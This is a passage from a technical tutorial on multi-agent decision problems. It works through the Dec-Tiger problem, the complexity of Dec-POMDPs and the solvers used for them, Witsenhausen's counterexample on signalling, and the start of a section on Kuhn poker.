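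Kao and Subramanian replace both the private histories and the common history with shorter summaries, which a neural network could learn from data. A good summary can be updated from one step to the next, and it predicts rewards and observations almost as well as the full history would. They bound how much reward a team can lose by planning with such summaries, in terms of the prediction errors and the number of steps left, and there is no loss if there are no errors. The bound is useful for judging a summary, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one.

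Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, do give such a guarantee for learning, under stronger assumptions. The agents must share part of their information, and observations must be informative enough to distinguish different beliefs about the world state. Remembering only recent common information is then nearly sufficient. Their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with quasi-polynomial computing time and data, meaning both grow faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Finding a team's best joint policy is harder than finding an equilibrium, and for that they need further assumptions about the structure of the problem.

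Ideally, the rescuers would choose what to tell each other. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, study agents that learn what to do and what to share when sharing carries a penalty. They show that this problem is intractable in general. The cases they can handle are "quasi-classical", which roughly means that if one agent's action affects what another observes, the second also knows what the first knew when it acted. Under some further conditions, they give planning and learning algorithms with quasi-polynomial complexity for several patterns of sharing.

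## The two-agent tiger problem: how difficulty grows with time

The rescuers each made a single choice. When agents act over several steps, each agent's history gets longer, and its policy has to specify an action for every history that could occur. The standard small example is the two-agent tiger problem, or Dec-Tiger. Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced it in 2003 in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, adapting an older single-agent puzzle.

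Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door. At every step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. The agents share one reward and cannot talk. The world has only two states, "tiger left" and "tiger right".

| Joint action | Tiger's side afterwards | What each agent hears |
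|---|---|---|
| both listen | unchanged | the correct side with probability 0.85, the wrong side with 0.15 |
| at least one opens a door | left or right, 0.5 each | "left" or "right", 0.5 each, whatever the state |

The two agents' hearing errors are independent. When both listen, both hear the correct side with probability 0.7225, both hear the wrong side with probability 0.0225, and they hear different sides with probability 0.255.

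| Joint action | Reward if tiger is left | Reward if tiger is right |
|---|---|---|
| both listen | −2 | −2 |
| both open left | −50 | 20 |
| both open right | 20 | −50 |
| they open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| one opens left, the other listens | −101 | 9 |
| one opens right, the other listens | 9 | −101 |

Opening a door restarts the problem, so it can run for any number of steps. The agents never see their reward and can hear only "left" or "right". An agent that listens while its partner opens a door therefore cannot tell that the door was opened. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) remarks that it would arguably be more natural to end the episode when a door is opened, or to let the agents see what is behind it.

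### Three steps of play

Suppose the tiger is on the left, and both agents follow the same plan: listen twice, then open the door opposite the sounds if both sounds agreed, and otherwise listen again. One possible run goes like this:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's belief in "tiger left" afterwards | Agent 2's belief in "tiger left" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | listens, hears "left" | listens, hears "right" | 0.85 | 0.15 |
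| 2 | listens, hears "left" | listens, hears "left" | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 3 | opens right | listens, hears "left" | 0.5 | 0.59 |

The team earns −2, −2 and 9. After step 3, agent 1 knows that the tiger's side is random again, but agent 2 does not. Because agent 2 knows the plan, it can calculate a 0.745 probability that agent 1 heard two matching sounds and so opened a door. If agent 1 did, agent 2's latest sound was noise. Otherwise both agents listened and the sound was informative. Agent 2's belief is therefore $0.745 \cdot 0.5 + 0.255 \cdot 0.85 \approx 0.59$. If it had treated the problem as its own private POMDP and assumed that nobody opened a door, its belief would have been 0.85.

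Like the rescuers, each agent therefore needs a belief that also covers what its partner has observed. Nair and colleagues compute this belief while holding the partner's policy fixed.

The plan makes the agents wait for a second sound because one sound is too risky. An agent that has heard "left" once believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, but its partner has heard "right" with probability 0.255. If both acted on one sound, that step would be worth

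$$0.7225 \cdot 20 - 0.0225 \cdot 50 - 0.255 \cdot 100 = -12.175,$$

compared with −2 for listening again. Nearly all of the damage comes from opening different doors. If the agents could compare sounds, they would open a door only when the sounds matched, and two steps would be worth about 10.8 in total. Without that, the best they can do in two steps is −4, by listening twice.

An agent cannot check whether its partner agrees, so it relies on whether the sounds it has heard agree with each other. After an agent hears "left" twice, the probability that its partner has heard "right" twice is only 0.044. The partner has also heard "left" twice with probability 0.70, and has heard one of each with probability 0.255, in which case it will listen and do no harm.

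### The best plans for short horizons

The number of steps is called the horizon. In *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) computed the optimal undiscounted values for horizons 2 to 6. The plans in the last column reach exactly those values.

| Horizon | Optimal value | A plan that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
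| 2 | −4 | listen twice |
| 3 | 5.19 | listen twice, open if both sounds agree |
| 4 | 4.80 | listen three times, open if all three agree |
| 5 | 7.03 | listen four times, open if at least three agree |
| 6 | 10.38 | carry out the three-step plan twice |

If the sounds an agent has heard don't agree well enough, it listens again instead of opening a door. With the three-step plan, both agents open the treasure door with probability 0.52 and one of them opens it alone with probability 0.37. They open different doors with probability 0.03.

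The value falls between horizons 3 and 4 because the agents must act at every step, and even listening reduces the reward by 2. Adding an idle step to the three-step plan would give a value of 3.19. Using the extra step to gather a third sound recovers only part of that loss.

The original paper by Nair and colleagues reports a different optimum for three steps, −6, which is the score for listening three times. That can't be right with the rewards they print, because if one agent always listens, the other can raise the score to −0.28 by opening a door after two matching sounds. Listening three times therefore isn't even an equilibrium. Their experiment may have differed from their tables.

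### Counting policies

A deterministic policy for one agent can be drawn as a tree. The root holds the first action. Below it is one branch for each possible observation, leading to the next action, and so on. With two observations and three steps, the tree has $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ nodes, and the policy picks an action for each. Two available actions would give $2^7 = 128$ policies. The tiger problem has three, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$. In general, an agent with $|A|$ actions, $|\Omega|$ observations and horizon $h$ has

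$$|A|^{\,(|\Omega|^h - 1)/(|\Omega| - 1)}$$

deterministic policies, and the number of joint policies is the product over all agents.

| Horizon | Nodes per tree | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 31 | $6.2 \times 10^{14}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 6 | 63 | $1.1 \times 10^{30}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{60}$ |

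This growth is doubly exponential, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. A tree with one more step combines one of three root actions with a smaller tree for each of the two sounds, so each extra step squares the number of policies per agent and then triples it. A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would need about two and a half days for horizon 4 and about 12 trillion years for horizon 5.

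The number of states has almost nothing to do with this growth in difficulty. As Oliehoek and colleagues point out, it affects a brute-force search only through the computation needed to evaluate each policy, which grows linearly with the number of states.

### What the complexity results say

Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy of a Dec-POMDP over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. The result also holds for Dec-MDPs, in which the agents' pooled observations would reveal the world state, so the problem can be this hard just because the agents see different things, even if nothing is hidden from all of them.

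The problem belongs to NEXP because a joint policy is exponentially large and a computer can calculate the value of a given policy in exponential time.

To show that nothing in NEXP is harder, Bernstein and colleagues started from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle gives a set of tile types, rules about which types may lie next to each other, and the size of a square board, and asks whether a legal tiling exists. Because the size is written as a binary number, a short description can specify an enormous board. The proof converts the puzzle into a task for two agents:

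1. The environment picks two squares of the board and tells each agent one of them, bit by bit.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own square without knowing the other's.
3. The team loses reward if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles may not touch.

Since any two squares can come up, the agents can be sure of never losing reward only if both use the same legal tiling of the whole board. Deciding whether such a joint policy exists therefore decides whether a legal tiling exists. The environment must stay small, but a world state that recorded both squares would need exponentially many values. The environment therefore stores only a few bits, has the agents repeat their squares back, and checks at random whether they report them correctly.

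For comparison, these are the worst cases for related problems with a limited number of steps:

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| one agent that sees the state (MDP) | P-complete |
| a team that observes nothing | NP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| one agent with partial observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete |
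| two competing teams with partial observations | complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One agent's planning problem is in PSPACE because the agent always knows its own history. A planner can work through the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, since the best action on one branch doesn't depend on what the agent would do on another. With two agents, the branches are no longer independent. Agent 1's best action after "left, left" depends on what agent 2 would do after each of agent 2's possible histories, and agent 2's best actions depend in turn on what agent 1 would do after its other histories.

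The last row is a 2007 result by Goldsmith and Mundhenk, who asked whether one team has a strategy that earns a positive expected reward against every strategy of an opposing team. Checking a proposed strategy now requires searching through the opponents' replies. The oracle, an imaginary device that answers NP questions in one step, handles that extra search.

Guaranteeing an approximate answer is no easier. Oliehoek and colleagues cite a 2003 proof that finding a joint policy within a fixed distance of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable even for one agent, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case.

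These results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every Dec-POMDP, but they don't show how hard any particular one is. The tiger problem is a single problem with two states, whereas the hard cases in the proof get larger and larger. The number of joint policies is also a poor guide to how hard a problem will be in practice. Oliehoek and colleagues tested their methods on both the tiger problem and Recycling Robots, in which two robots collect rubbish and have to keep their batteries charged. The two problems have the same number of actions and observations per agent, and hence exactly as many joint policies. Within an hour and two gigabytes of memory, their best method solved Recycling Robots for 70 steps and the tiger problem for 6.

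### How exact solvers cope

With one agent, dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, keeping the best action for each belief. Sokota (2020), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, explains that this doesn't carry over directly to one member of a team because the value of what an agent knows depends on its teammates' policies. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein's 2004 algorithm therefore keeps a set of policy trees for each agent and discards a tree only if the agent can do as well without it, whatever its partner does. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, work through the algorithm on the tiger problem.

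For the last step, each agent has three trees, one per action. The algorithm then combines these into every possible two-step tree, giving each agent $3 \cdot 3^2 = 27$. It prunes a tree if some random mixture of the agent's other trees does at least as well for both positions of the tiger and against every tree the partner still has. A linear programme can test this. Removing one agent's trees leaves fewer cases to check for the other, so the algorithm alternates between the agents until it can't prune any more trees.

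In the tiger problem, some of this pruning is easy to do by hand. After opening a door, an agent hears only noise, so a tree that opens a door and then reacts differently to "left" and "right" is equivalent to choosing at random between two trees that ignore the sound. Each agent can drop 12 such trees, which leaves at most 15. The next round then builds at most $3 \cdot 15^2 = 675$ three-step trees instead of 2,187, but the number still roughly squares at every step. The algorithm also has to keep trees that are useful only with a strange partner, such as one that always opens the left door.

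Heuristic search starts from the first step instead. It fixes the team's early decisions and adds their expected reward to an optimistic bound on what the later decisions could earn, for example by assuming that the agents can pool their observations. If the total is below the value of a complete joint policy already found, the search can skip every policy that begins with those decisions. In the two-step tiger problem, any joint first action other than both agents listening has an expected reward of at most −15. The tiger's side is then random, so the last step adds at most −2, for a total of at most −17. Listening twice earns −4, so the search can discard eight of the nine joint first actions, and with them 648 of the 729 joint policies.

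The optimistic bound for listening first is about 10.8, well above the true −4. Loose bounds like this make the search examine many policies that turn out to be bad. Oliehoek and colleagues reduce the work by losslessly merging histories that imply the same probabilities for the world state and the partner's history. After both agents have listened twice, "left, right" and "right, left" are equivalent, so each agent has three cases to plan for instead of four. At horizon 4, merging cut the search from 563 seconds to 0.27. They also generate the continuations of a partial policy one at a time, most promising first, which made horizon 6 feasible, in 46 seconds. In Recycling Robots, merging leaves at most about four pairs of histories at any step, which explains why the horizon hardly matters there.

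Planning over occupancy states, introduced with the rescue problem, is another exact approach. Karabulut and Braun instead address growth with the number of agents. If agents are interchangeable, it is enough to count how many follow each policy, and the number of cases then grows only polynomially with the size of the team. For two agents and two steps of the tiger problem, this only reduces 729 joint policies to 378, and it does not slow the growth with the horizon.

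Solvers that give up the guarantee can handle much larger problems. Nair and colleagues improved one agent's policy at a time, as in the person-by-person approach. Using dynamic programming for the single-agent part, they reached horizon 7 in 30 seconds on a 2003 computer. Like the rescuers, the agents can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. This happened when the researchers removed the penalty for both agents opening the right-hand door when the tiger is behind it. Opening that door together then earns 10 per step on average, or 20 over two steps, but the method sometimes stopped at −4, with both agents listening. Neither agent gains by changing its policy alone, because opening a door while the other listens still risks −101. Restarting from several random policies solved the problem. Sokota tested another approximate method on two games with up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds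 of actions, and it found an optimal joint policy in most runs.

### Finite-state controllers

A policy tree doubles in size with every step, so it can't be used for a task that goes on indefinitely. A finite-state controller replaces the tree with a fixed number of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, or a distribution over actions, and which node to move to next after each possible observation.

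Six nodes are enough to repeat the three-step tiger plan forever:

| Node | Action | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | listen | one left | one right |
| one left | listen | two left | mixed |
| one right | listen | mixed | two right |
| two left | open right | start | start |
| two right | open left | start | start |
| mixed | listen | start | start |

At the "mixed" node, each agent ignores what it hears so that both start a new round of listening at the same time.

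Evaluating a pair of controllers is straightforward. If the agents are at nodes $q_1$ and $q_2$ and the world state is $s$, the expected reward from then on is

$$V(q_1, q_2, s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{o} O(o \mid s',a)\, V(q_1', q_2', s'),$$

where $a$ is the joint action the two nodes specify and $q_i'$ is the node that agent $i$ moves to after observing $o_i$. For the tiger controllers this is a system of 72 linear equations. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pair scores about 13.4 from the start. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives 59.8 for the best centralised policy, which can use both agents' sounds.

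Finding good controllers is much harder than evaluating them. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) fixes the number of nodes and treats the choice of actions and moves between nodes as one large nonlinear optimisation problem. On the tiger problem, this clearly outperformed an earlier method that improved controllers incrementally and depended heavily on the starting controller. A shared random signal raised the scores further. It carries no information about the tiger, but it lets the agents randomise together, which reduces the risk of opening different doors.

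Both of these methods require the transition and observation functions. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) combines finite memory with reinforcement learning for a class of games that includes teams. The rule for updating the memory is fixed in advance. The agents learn only how to act on the memory's contents, by repeatedly making actions more likely if they do better than the policy's average. Yang and Doan prove that the agents' average distance from an equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates, down to a floor that depends on how much relevant information the memory loses. The proof assumes that the agents know exactly how much better each action is, which leaves open how much data they would need to estimate it.

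In Yang and Doan's experiments, agents with memory remember the last two steps. On a ten-step version of the tiger problem, they earned consistently more than agents with a reactive policy, which act on the current observation alone. On a problem in which two transmitters share a channel, the reactive policy failed to learn. Yang and Doan show the gain as learning curves but don't give a number for it. Their memory also includes the partner's last two observations, which agents in the 2003 problem never receive, so some of the gain may come from sharing information rather than from remembering it. Memory should still help here, because the optimum of −4 for two steps means that a single sound never justifies opening a door, and an agent has to remember the first sound to know whether the second agrees with it.

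## Witsenhausen's counterexample: actions that change what another agent sees

In the tiger problem, an agent can spoil what its partner hears by opening a door, but it has no way to make the sounds clearer. In other problems, one agent's action can make another's observation more informative. The standard example comes from the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, who published it in 1968. It has two agents, which control theorists call controllers, and each acts once:

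1. The world starts in state $X_0$, a number with a normal distribution, mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. The first controller sees $X_0$ exactly and adds $U_1$ to it, which gives $X_1 = X_0 + U_1$.
3. The second controller sees only $Y = X_1 + N$, where $N$ is normal noise with standard deviation 1.
4. The second controller subtracts $U_2$, which leaves $X_2 = X_1 - U_2$.

The team wants the final state to be close to zero and pays for the first controller's move. Its expected cost is

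$$J = k^2\,\mathbb{E}[U_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[X_2^2].$$

The first controller observes the state exactly but is penalized for the size of its action. The second has no such penalty but receives only a noisy observation of the state. If the reward is the negative of the cost, the problem is a Dec-POMDP with continuous states, actions and observations.

For any fixed first policy, the second controller's best reply is to subtract the expected value of $X_1$ given $Y$, so the only choice left is how $X_1$ depends on $X_0$. The problem has the three features that make control problems easy for a single controller: the state changes by addition, the costs are squares, and the noise is normal. With these features, a single controller's best policy is linear, meaning that it multiplies what it knows by constants. Witsenhausen's problem is a counterexample to the natural expectation that the same holds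 for a team.

### Linear policies and a two-point policy

Most work on the problem uses $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$. If the first controller cancels the whole state, the team's expected loss is $k^2\sigma^2 = 1$. If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate $X_0$ through the noise, and its expected squared error is $25/26 \approx 0.9615$.

A linear first policy sets $X_1 = \alpha X_0$, and the cost is then

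$$J(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^2 + \frac{25\alpha^2}{1 + 25\alpha^2}.$$

*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that the minimum is exactly 0.96 and that two policies reach it. One cancels nearly all of the state ($\alpha \approx 0.042$), and the other leaves it almost unchanged ($\alpha \approx 0.958$). Either is only 0.16% better than doing nothing.

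Witsenhausen's alternative has the first controller move every positive state to $h$ and every negative state to $-h$. The second controller then subtracts $h \tanh(hY)$, which is close to $h$ or $-h$ unless the reading is near zero. With $h = 5$, the first move costs

$$0.04 \cdot \left(25 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 5\sqrt{2/\pi} + 25\right) \approx 0.4042,$$

and the second controller's errors add about 0.00002. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, recomputed the total as 0.4043. Zhu and Başar lower it to about 0.365 by tuning $h$, which ends up close to 4.

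More levels reduce the cost of the first move, because the nearest level is then closer. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) reports a cost of 0.1712 with seven levels, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) reached 0.16692462 without assuming anything about the policy's shape, in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. According to Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, a 2017 algorithm then set the record. The exact optimum is still unknown.

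| First policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| cancel the whole state | 1 |
| do nothing | 0.9615 |
| best linear policy | 0.96 |
| two points, ±5 | 0.4043 |
| two points, tuned | 0.365 |
| seven levels | 0.1712 |
| search by Kron and colleagues | 0.1669 |

### The first action is also a message

The second controller only needs to know the state's current value, not its starting value. Under the two-point policy it only has to tell 5 from −5, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 causes a mistake less than once in three million times. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering, 2025) describes the first controller as having a dual role, because the same action controls the state and transmits information. This is called signalling. The controllers have no separate channel, so the state itself carries the message, as card plays do in Hanabi.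 Some of the particle worlds discussed later give agents an explicit message channel instead.

A linear policy signals badly because it leaves $X_1$ normally distributed. If $X_1$ has variance $v$, the second controller's expected squared error is $v/(1+v)$, which is small only when $v$ is small. To bring the error down to about 0.04, the first controller has to remove 96% of the state, at a cost of 0.92. The two-point policy leaves the variance at 25 and still reduces the error to almost zero.

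The gap can be much larger than it is at the usual parameters. Lu and Li cite a 1999 proof by Mitter and Sahai that, for suitable $k$ and $\sigma$, policies with discrete levels can beat the best linear policy by an arbitrarily large factor.

In the best policies that numerical searches have found, the steps slope slightly upwards. Zhao and colleagues explain this as a compromise between two designs. If the penalty on effort is small, flat steps are good because the second agent can easily identify them. If the penalty is large, they propose making the move itself a step function, for example always shifting the state towards zero by a fixed amount, so that $X_1$ rises one for one with $X_0$ between jumps. A slightly sloped step lies between the two. Wu and Verdú proved in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that the optimal $X_1$ is a strictly increasing function of $X_0$, so exactly flat steps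 are never optimal.

### Who knows what when they act

If the second controller could also see $X_0$, the problem would be trivial. The first controller would do nothing, the second would subtract $X_0$, and the cost would be 0. The difficulty comes from the information structure, which specifies what each agent knows when it acts. Control theorists distinguish three kinds:

- In a **classical** structure, everyone who acts later knows everything that earlier agents knew. A single agent with perfect memory is the simplest case.
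- In a **partially nested**, or quasi-classical, structure, this has to hold only when the earlier agent's action affects what the later one observes.
- In a **nonclassical** structure, some agent's observation depends on the action of another whose information it lacks.

Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear policies remain optimal for teams with partially nested information if the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal. Signalling is pointless in such a team because an agent that knows what an earlier agent knew, and knows its policy, can work out the earlier action and learns nothing new by observing the action's effects.

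The two rescuers have a partially nested structure because neither one's action affects the other's signal. The tiger problem is nonclassical because opening a door changes what the partner hears, and the partner doesn't know which sounds led to that choice. Witsenhausen's problem is also nonclassical. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) point out in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* that this rules out ordinary dynamic programming, because the second controller doesn't have the first one's observation.

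Linear policies can be optimal even for teams with a nonclassical structure. Lu and Li cite a result by Bansal and Başar that linear policies are optimal for a family of such teams if the cost contains no product of the two decisions. For example, they would be optimal if the second controller had to guess the original state $X_0$ instead of the current state $X_1$. The first controller would then have no reason to make its output easy to guess, and a linear signal is the most efficient way to transmit a normal variable through normal noise.

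### The exact boundary

In Witsenhausen's problem itself, linear policies are optimal for some values of $k$ and $\sigma$. Lu and Li found exactly which ones. If $\sigma \le 1/2$, a linear policy is optimal for every positive $k$. If $\sigma > 1/2$, it is optimal exactly when $k$ is at least

$$k_c(\sigma) = (2 - q)\sqrt{1 - q^2},$$

where $q$ is the solution between 0 and 1 of

$$\sigma^2 q (2 - q)(1 + q)^2 = 1.$$

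The threshold is about 1.57 at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.98 at $\sigma = 5$, and it approaches 2 as $\sigma$ grows. The usual parameters, with $k = 0.2$, are therefore well inside the nonlinear region.

One half of the proof shows how signalling can help even when effort is fairly expensive. Suppose the first policy multiplies large states by roughly $\alpha$. The second controller shrinks its readings towards zero, so for extreme states its error grows in proportion to the state. The controllers could agree on an exception. If $X_0$ is above some huge value $T$, the first controller moves it to $cT$, where $c$ is slightly more than 1, and the second treats any reading close to $cT$ as exactly $cT$. This pays if $T$ is large enough and

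$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1/\sigma^2} < c < 1 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}.$$

The lower limit ensures that ordinary states rarely produce a reading near $cT$, and the upper limit keeps the control penalty for the move small. For instance, at $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 1$, the best linear policy has $\alpha \approx 0.9985$, and any $c$ between about 1.02 and 1.038 works. Such a $c$ always exists below the boundary, so no linear policy is optimal there. The other half of the proof shows that no policy beats the best linear one on or above the boundary.

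The theorem contradicts two earlier claims. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* took $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 1$ as a case where a linear policy is optimal, but this case lies below the boundary, so linear policies are suboptimal. Zhao and colleagues concluded from simulations that at $\sigma^2 = 10$ linear policies are suboptimal for every positive $k$. Lu and Li's formula shows that they are optimal once $k$ reaches about 1.95. This is easy to miss in simulations because the best linear policy at that point changes the state by only about 0.2%.

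The advantage of nonlinear policies can also be too small to find. Lu and Li searched numerically at 192 combinations of $k$ and $\sigma$ and found improvements on the best linear policy at 39 of the 106 points below the boundary and at none of the 86 above it. At the other 67 points below the boundary, the gain may come only from extreme states that almost never occur.

### Why the optimal policy has no simple formula

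Lu and Li also show that below the boundary no optimal first policy is "tame". Roughly, a function is tame if it can be defined in a system of formulas that can only describe sets of numbers made up of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials, roots and exponentials are tame, and so is any function that joins finitely many such pieces. A sine wave over the whole number line isn't tame, because it crosses zero at infinitely many separate points.

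The ratio $X_1/X_0$ stays bounded under an optimal policy, so if the policy were tame, the ratio would eventually stop going up and down and settle at a limit. The agreed exception for extreme states rules out such a limit below the boundary. The ratio must therefore keep swinging between two different values as the state grows, as it would for a staircase with infinitely many steps that keep getting wider.

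Neural networks with the usual activation functions are tame, so no finite network of this kind can represent an optimal first policy exactly. This matters less in practice, because tame policies can still be nearly optimal, and Lu and Li don't claim otherwise. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) proves that if the observations are rounded to a sufficiently fine finite grid, the best policies for the rounded problem come as close to the true optimum as desired.

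Finding the best policy on a grid may still be hard. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) studies versions with $n$ equally likely starting states and noise that takes at most $n^2$ values. For some of these, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that costs less than about $n^2$ times the optimum. That result allows unusual noise distributions, but for normal noise, some policies provably cost within a constant factor of the optimum.

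### More than two stages

Zhu and Başar extend the problem to a chain of controllers. The first sees the state exactly, and each later one sees only a noisy version of the state its predecessor left. A controller in the middle has to respond to one signal and send another with the same action. To keep the problem manageable, Zhu and Başar require every controller except the last to use a linear policy. The variance of the current state then summarizes everything the earlier controllers did, so dynamic programming works again.

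With three controllers, noise of variance 1 at both links, and the usual $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$ for both paid moves, they ran a search from 121 starting points and found three local minima:

| Local minimum | Controller 1 removes | Controller 2 removes | Cost of moves | Final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relay | 49% of the state | 75% of its reading | 0.410 | 0.492 | 0.901 |
| cancel | 95% of the state | 5% of its reading | 0.909 | 0.049 | 0.958 |
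| defer | 5% of the state | 5% of its reading | 0.005 | 0.953 | 0.958 |

The relay, in which the first two controllers share the work, is best only if the initial variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Cancelling is best below that range, and deferring is best above it. The best policy changes abruptly at each threshold, although the problem barely changes. The search covered only linear signalling, so it doesn't show how many local minima the full three-stage problem has.

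### Why learning gets stuck

The original problem already has several local minima. Among linear policies, there are two, at $\alpha \approx 0.042$ and $\alpha \approx 0.958$, separated by a local maximum at $\alpha \approx 0.30$, where the cost is about 1.18. Gradient descent on $\alpha$ converges to one minimum or the other depending on which side of the maximum it starts, and both are far worse than the two-point policy.

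More flexible policies don't necessarily solve this. Each controller's best reply to a linear policy is linear, so a person-by-person search that starts with a linear policy will only find linear policies, even if it can choose any function. Each of the two best linear policies, together with its best reply, is a Nash equilibrium.

To do better, both controllers have to change together. The table shows the expected cost when each controller uses either its part of the linear equilibrium with $\alpha \approx 0.958$ or its part of the two-point policy with $h = 5$:

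| | Second controller expects the linear policy | Second controller expects two points |
|---|---|---|
| First controller is linear | 0.96 | 9.7 |
| First controller uses two points | 1.37 | 0.40 |

If the first controller starts to send a clear signal but the second still interprets it the old way, the team does worse than before. If the second starts to look for a signal that the first isn't sending, the team does much worse still. The rescuers faced a similar problem, but their actions didn't affect their signals. Here, the distribution of the second controller's observations changes with the first controller's policy, so the second can learn the wrong response from data collected earlier in training.

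The more successful searches make larger changes to the policy. Tseng's solver combines two kinds of update. The first uses derivatives to adjust each action slightly. The second tries actions that the policy already takes for nearby observations, so an observation close to a jump in the policy can switch to the step on the other side. The 2017 algorithm used 19 updates of the first kind for each one of the second, although the second kind reduced the cost more. Dividing the updates according to how well each kind was working made the search about three times as fast.

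In *Learning approaches to the Witsenhausen counterexample from a view of potential games*, Li, Marden and Shamma applied a learning rule from game theory to a discretized version of the problem. Each player responds to an average of the others' past actions, with older actions given less weight, and sometimes repeats its own previous action. This gave a better solution than any known at the time. Another approach starts with randomized policies and gradually removes the randomness, which helps it avoid poor local minima. All these searches could use the cost formula and the noise distribution, which agents that learn only from their own observations and rewards would not have.

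## Kuhn poker: private cards, bluffing and equilibrium

In the problems so far, the agents shared one reward, so an action that revealed useful information to another agent helped the team. In Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller even accepts a penalty to make the state easy for the second controller to estimate. When agents have opposed interests, an action that reveals private information helps the opponent. The smallest standard example is a three-card game that Harold Kuhn published in 1950 as a simplified form of poker.

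The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down.

1. Player 1 either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one chip.
2. After a bet, player 2 either folds, which gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet.
3. After a check, player 2 either checks too or bets one chip. If player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls.

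If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains one chip if a player folds or both players check, and two chips if a player calls a bet. The loser loses the same amount, so the game is a zero-sum POSG with two agents and $R_2 = -R_1$.

### What each player sees

The world state contains both cards and the bets so far. At the deal, each player privately observes its own card. After that, private observations are empty, and the public observation is the move just made. A showdown makes both cards public. Only one player moves at a time, so the other player's only action is an empty one.

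Kovařík and colleagues call a model that separates private and public observations a factored-observation stochastic game. They draw Kuhn poker as three trees, which track the world state, what player 1 knows, and what an onlooker who sees no cards would know (the public tree). The betting has nine positions, counting the start and the endings. The world-state tree repeats them for each of the six deals, making 54 positions. Player 1's tree repeats them for each of the three cards, making 27 if we ignore what a showdown reveals. The public tree has nine.

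Suppose player 1 receives the queen, player 2 receives the jack, and player 1 bets:

| View | Contents | World states that fit |
|---|---|---|
| world state | queen, jack, bet | 1 |
| player 1 | queen, bet | 2 |
| player 2 | jack, bet | 2 |
| public | bet | 6 |

An information set is a set of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. When player 2 holds the jack and faces a bet, player 1 could hold the queen or the king, so this information set contains two positions. Each player has six information sets, two for each card. A policy must treat all positions in an information set alike, so it needs only six probabilities. Garrido-Merchán compares this with listing every deterministic policy, which gives $2^6 = 64$ policies for each player and turns the game into a 64-by-64 table.

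Kuhn's tree model has information sets but no observations. The information sets group positions only for the player about to move, so the tree doesn't record what the other player knows at that moment. For example, player 2 might look at its card straight after the deal or only after player 1 has acted. The tree is the same in both cases, because player 2 knows the same things whenever it has to decide.

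This doesn't change how anyone should play, but it matters for algorithms that split a game into parts, because they must track which information is public at each point. Kovařík and colleagues show that the classical tree doesn't always determine this, because different games can have the same tree. They also tested the best earlier method for reconstructing public information in limit Texas hold'em, a full-size poker game with fixed bet sizes. The method produced only five public states along one sequence of play where they expected 12, and these five didn't match the betting rounds.

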